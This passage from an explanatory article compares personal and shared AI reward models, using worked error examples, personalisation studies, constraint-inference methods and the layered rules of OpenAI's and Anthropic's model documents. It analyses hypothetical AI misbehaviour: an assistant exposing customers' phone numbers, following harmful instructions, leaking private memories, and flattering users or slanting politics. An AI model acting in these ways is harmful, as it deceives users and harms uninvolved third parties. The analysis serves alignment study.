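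Negotiation also needs someone to decide who takes part. Talks about car-free streets could include residents, shopkeepers, delivery drivers and commuters from other towns, and the outcome may depend as much on who is invited as on what they argue. A jury operator who assigns seats and a developer who picks the population for a distributional model face the same choice.

Letting each city, profession or firm set its own rules avoids having to find one answer for everybody. A steerable model would follow whichever rules applied. This suits disagreements that stay within local boundaries. But local rules can entrench local abuses, such as hiring through personal connections, and someone outside has to decide when to overrule them. Local authorities can also overlap. If a firm's London office forbids its assistant to share customer records and its Paris office requires it to, an assistant that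 serves both offices can't follow both rules. Someone then has to decide which office has authority over each record.

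## When does a personal model do better than a shared one?

Personalisation means fitting a system's behaviour to one user or operator. If the shop owner and the solicitor each had their own assistant, they would not have to agree on how it should behave. But each assistant would have to learn one person's preferences from that person's ratings alone, which would be few and sometimes inconsistent.

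### How many ratings it takes

Suppose an assistant has to choose how long to make its replies. People's preferred lengths have a variance of 1, and each rating equals a person's preferred length plus random error with a variance of 4. If the assistant gives everyone the average preferred length, its expected squared error is 1, however many ratings it collects. If it uses only the average of n ratings from the user, its expected squared error is 4/n. The personal average is worse with one to three ratings, equal with four and better with five or more.

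A weighted mix does better than both. If the user's own average has weight w and the population's average has the rest, the expected squared error is w² × 4/n + (1 − w)² × 1. The best weight is n/(n + 4), which gives an error of 4/(n + 4):

| Ratings from the user | Shared average | Personal average | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

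The mix helps only if the weight is about right. After one rating, the best weight on it is 0.2. A system that gave it a weight of 0.5 would have an error of 1.25, which is worse than if it ignored the user.

The break-even point is the noise variance divided by the variance between people, so it depends on the task. In the text-labelling study by Abercrombie and colleagues, this ratio was about 3.4, so someone would have to label the same item four times before their own average predicted them better than the group's average did. On the most evenly divided kidney choice, the ratio was just under 1, so one answer was about enough.

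Hardly anyone will rate the same AI answer four times, and people care about much more than an answer's length. A personal model therefore has to estimate a person's tastes from their ratings of different answers, supplemented by other people's ratings.

### Borrowing from other users

Training a separate reward model for each person usually fails because each person provides too few comparisons. As Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Adapts to Any*, the model overfits, learning random quirks in those comparisons along with the person's tastes.

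Some developers instead train one model for everyone and give it a profile of each user. The profile can be a written description, some of the person's earlier choices, or a list of numbers inferred from those choices. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) infers a hidden profile from some of a user's comparisons and then scores the answers in the rest. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) examines whether a single model can infer a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. Cai and colleagues object that a profile based on so little information is too coarse to tell users apart.

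Another design scores every answer on the same features, such as brevity and formality, and lets each person weight them differently. Suppose the solicitor gives brevity a weight of 0.5 and formality a weight of 2, and the shop owner does the reverse:

| | Brevity | Formality | Solicitor's score | Shop owner's score | Score with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.50 |
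| Draft B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each person would choose their own favourite draft 74% of the time. A model using the average of their weights would score the drafts equally, so it would often send each person the wrong one.

With this design, the system has to learn only a few numbers about a new user. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), the system learns the features from many people's ratings, freezes them, and then estimates a new user's weights from a few examples. The features need not be ones people can name. An earlier theoretical paper, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024), assumes that everyone's true reward function is a weighted sum of the same features. If that assumption is wrong, the model will fit some people poorly whatever weights it uses.

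Cai and colleagues also train the starting weights, which all users share. They split each training user's comparisons into two sets. The system adjusts the shared weights to fit the first set, then checks the result on the second. It uses the errors on the second set to improve both the shared weights and the features, so that it adapts better to the next user. Users whose preferences are harder to learn count for more in training, which keeps the majority from determining everything. Cai and colleagues report that their method adapted to people from a few examples better than the other methods they tested.

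*PerSPL* (2026) instead addresses the shortage of ratings by adding a large pool of unrated answers and having the system predict how each user would have judged them. These predictions can differ between users, but their quality is limited by the information the system already has about each person.

### Gains on artificial and real users

Published gains from personal reward models range from very large to none. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that its personal model identified the preferred text 93.8% of the time on one test set and 94.6% on another, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for a general reward model. It scored highest of the models tested even with only one example from each person. However, the two test sets, CCAT and CMCC, are best known from research on identifying authors. Each person's writing style is consistent and differs a lot from other people's, so a personal model should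 need few examples to beat a shared one.

Ratings of chatbot answers are a harder test for personal models. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a model that splits each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part. Setting every personal part to zero turns it into a shared model, so the change in accuracy measures how much personalisation contributes.

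They tried it on Community Alignment, the dataset of comparisons from five countries, using 200 English-language participants with a median of 225 comparisons each. An existing general reward model predicted 64% of the choices held back for testing, and the new model predicted 67%. The whole improvement came from the common part. Adding the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Personalisation didn't help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

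Personal weights didn't help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the common weights to 140 people, then learned personal weights for the other 60 from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. With five comparisons, personal weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, much as in the example of giving a single rating too much weight. With more comparisons, the loss shrank towards zero, but personal weights never beat the common ones.

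On Community Alignment and PRISM, a model fitted to a randomly chosen stranger predicted a person's choices about as well as a model fitted to that person.

A method that couldn't detect personal tastes would produce the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 artificial users with known preferences. These users disagreed on 37% of the pairs of answers. A shared model was right 52% of the time and a user's own model 91%. The researchers then added an artificial preference to the numerical representations of PRISM's real answers, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So people in PRISM had given enough ratings to reveal a strong personal preference of that kind, though perhaps not a weaker one.

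Some earlier evidence for personal weights now looks doubtful. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy reported for LoRe, a well-known method, and got lower results. After corresponding with LoRe's creators, they attribute the difference to a bug in how the released code prepared the data. In their corrected comparison, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, fewer than the general reward model it started from.

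LoRe also requires every weight to be zero or more, so if the only feature is length, it can't represent someone who prefers shorter answers. On the artificial users, LoRe with one feature was right 51% of the time, while a model that allowed negative weights was right 89%. But opposite tastes were rare among the real users, with only 13 of 1,000 single-feature fits giving someone a negative weight.

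Many studies have still found that people disagree about which answers they want, but much of that disagreement may be noise. In the small retest described earlier, people preferred the same chatbot answer both times in 68% of comparisons. If their two choices were independent, no model, even a personal one, could have predicted more than about 80% of them. That limit is still higher than 67%, although a better shared model might close some of the gap.

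People's differences may also depend on the subject. Someone might want religious comfort after a death and secular advice about a career, and a few general weights would average the two. The representations may also lack details that matter to only some people, because they came from a reward model built to predict what people prefer in general. The artificial preference added to PRISM would not reveal this loss, because the researchers put that preference directly into the representations.

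On these two datasets, inferring someone's general tastes from the answers they picked has not yet shown a reliable benefit. This does not rule out other forms of personalisation. Earlier permission choices did help to predict later ones, and people who explicitly ask for short answers can get them without any reward model.

### Telling a shared limit from a personal one

A system that learns constraints from people's behavior has to determine whether each constraint applies to one person or to everyone. If ten people tidy their inboxes and none of them deletes a contract, they may all be following a rule, or they may have had no reason to delete one.

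Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer such rules from demonstrations. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the system first computes the best way to do the task without constraints. If an expert avoids part of that route, the system treats that part as forbidden and finds the next best route. It repeats this comparison until its behaviour matches the expert's. Different combinations of goals and limits can explain the same behaviour, so most methods assume the goals are known. Many also assume only one kind of expert.

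MM-ICRL, a 2023 method that Liu and colleagues list among methods for multiple agents, allows for more than one kind of expert. It groups unlabelled demonstrations by the kind of expert likely to have produced them, then infers a separate set of constraints for each kind. It could represent both a solicitor who may not delete mail and a shop owner who may.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) make the opposite choice in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method, MOCI, gives each kind of expert its own preferences but assumes that the same constraints bind all of them. It repeats these steps:

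1. Estimate how likely it is that each kind of expert produced each demonstration.
2. Adjust each kind's preferences to fit the demonstrations it probably produced.
3. Consider every place that no expert visited, and forbid the one whose removal makes the demonstrations most probable. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

The third step works because forbidding a place rules out alternatives the experts could have chosen. Suppose four routes are equally attractive, two of them cross a certain square, and none of 20 demonstrations crosses it. Closing the square raises the probability of each remaining route from 1/4 to 1/2, which doubles the probability of every demonstration. In the logarithmic units MOCI uses, the gain is 0.69 per demonstration. If the square were on only one of 100 equally attractive routes, the gain would be 0.01, and the square would stay open under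 a threshold of 0.05.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with two kinds of simulated traveller, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI received ten routes from each, mixed together and unlabelled. On a grid of 25 squares, the constraints it inferred had a mean squared error of 0.027, equivalent to getting less than one square wrong. Two earlier methods had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, equivalent to getting about six and nine squares wrong.

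Separating the two kinds of preference contributed little to this. When Shah and colleagues made MOCI treat all the travellers as one kind, it still found 93.5% of the forbidden squares, against 95.5% for the full version. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs. About one in eight squares that the full version marked as forbidden was open, usually because neither traveller had a reason to go there.

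MOCI only considers places that no expert visited, so a single visit by anyone rules out a constraint for everyone. If one person in a firm deleted a contract by accident, the method would infer that deleting contracts was allowed. Because the shop owner deletes mail freely, it would also treat the solicitor's refusal to delete anything as a strong dislike that enough benefit could outweigh. Inferring separate constraints for each kind of person would avoid both problems, but each set would be based on fewer demonstrations. MOCI forbade more open squares when it had very few demonstrations, so the trade-off between shared and personal averages also applies to constraints.

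The method also requires the number of kinds of expert to be set in advance, and it handles only absolute prohibitions. Shah and colleagues suggest using it for cancer treatment, where patients share safety limits but differ over how much suffering they would accept for a longer life. Nobody has yet tested it on people.

### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

AI companies don't wait for an algorithm to find the common limits. They write them down, and let businesses and users adjust the rest. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the hard rules described earlier are the common limits, and the defaults come in two strengths:

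| Kind of rule | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Only OpenAI | Don't help anyone make a bomb |
| Firm default | An explicit instruction from a developer or user | Approach questions objectively |
| Weak default | An instruction, or a hint from the context | Keep a professional tone |

Developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules in the rulebook's October 2026 version are still adjustable defaults.

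That version allows more personalisation of style than of opinion. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to people's preferences, and it added guidance on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. But the model may take a particular perspective only when someone explicitly asks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It should not infer one from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

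A wrong guess about the tone a user wants does little harm, and the user will often correct it in the next message, but a wrong guess about their politics could slant many answers before they noticed.

Inferring a user's deeper wishes carries a similar risk. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Model Spec about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Under the spec, the model can point this out, but a guess that the user will change their mind does not allow it to act as if they already had.

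The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is also layered. A few hard constraints apply to everyone. Businesses that build products on Claude ("operators") can widen or narrow the defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust whatever operators leave open. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's puts more emphasis on character.

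Neither arrangement determines which layer a rule belongs in, and companies change their minds. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects, such as unexpected changes to a user's files, from the fixed layer to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move but says it may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.

### What a user's own ratings leave out

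The strongest reason for fixed limits is that a user's ratings measure only what the user wants. Suppose a sales manager's assistant pastes customers' phone numbers into a public document. Each time, this saves the manager effort worth 1 point and harms each customer by 5. The manager's ratings will show a benefit of 1, and more ratings will only reinforce that estimate. A shared reward model trained on thousands of managers' ratings would have the same error, because the customers never rate anything. Protecting third parties therefore requires a rule that accounts for their interests. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information as a purpose of its fixed rules.

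Ratings from one person are also a poor guide to rare dangers, such as losing the three contracts among 10,000 messages. If a thousand users with similar inboxes each rated the assistant's handling of 50 random messages, together they would see about 15 contracts, but nearly every user would see none. Even if every user would want a limit for such rare cases, it has to come from pooled experience or from someone who anticipated the problem.

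A user may also want something dangerous. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called harmful instructions particularly challenging because empowering the user then conflicts directly with preventing harm. A personal model would follow such instructions because it is designed only to fit the user.

Privacy also counts against personal models, because they need a record of what each person likes. An assistant that knows its owner is getting divorced can keep the lawyer's messages private, but it could also mention the lawyer in a calendar that the family shares. Under OpenAI's new guidance on context, the model should not reveal private information, which reduces the risk, but the record still exists. A shared model with adjustable settings needs to store only the settings. The companies' documents offer reasoning but no measurements of how often personal memories leak in this way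 or whether users would accept the risk for better answers.

Personal models could also reinforce what people already believe. Suppose a user picks the answer that supports their politics in 60% of comparisons. As in the earlier newsletter example, a model trained on those choices would give the supportive answer 98% of the time. If another user leaned equally far the other way, their pooled choices would split evenly, and a shared model trained on them would have no slant.

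However, pooling people's choices cancels out only opposite tastes. If everyone picks the more flattering answer 60% of the time, a shared model will also flatter 98% of the time. The experiments on steering models towards groups changed several measures of sycophancy in different directions, but they don't show how large either effect would be for individuals. A rule that the model must be objective covers both cases, if training makes the model follow it.

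Shared rules stay wrong for anyone who differs from the average. In the reply-length example, the shared error remained at 1 no matter how much data the assistant collected. For questions of value, someone also has to choose the rule. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It says it therefore imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models.

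Letting users override objectivity with an explicit instruction is a compromise between a personal model and a shared one. The user only has to write one sentence, which OpenAI requires so that the change stays visible. But memory weakens this safeguard. A user who asks for a partisan answer once, to prepare for a debate, might still get partisan answers months later if the assistant stores the request as a general preference.
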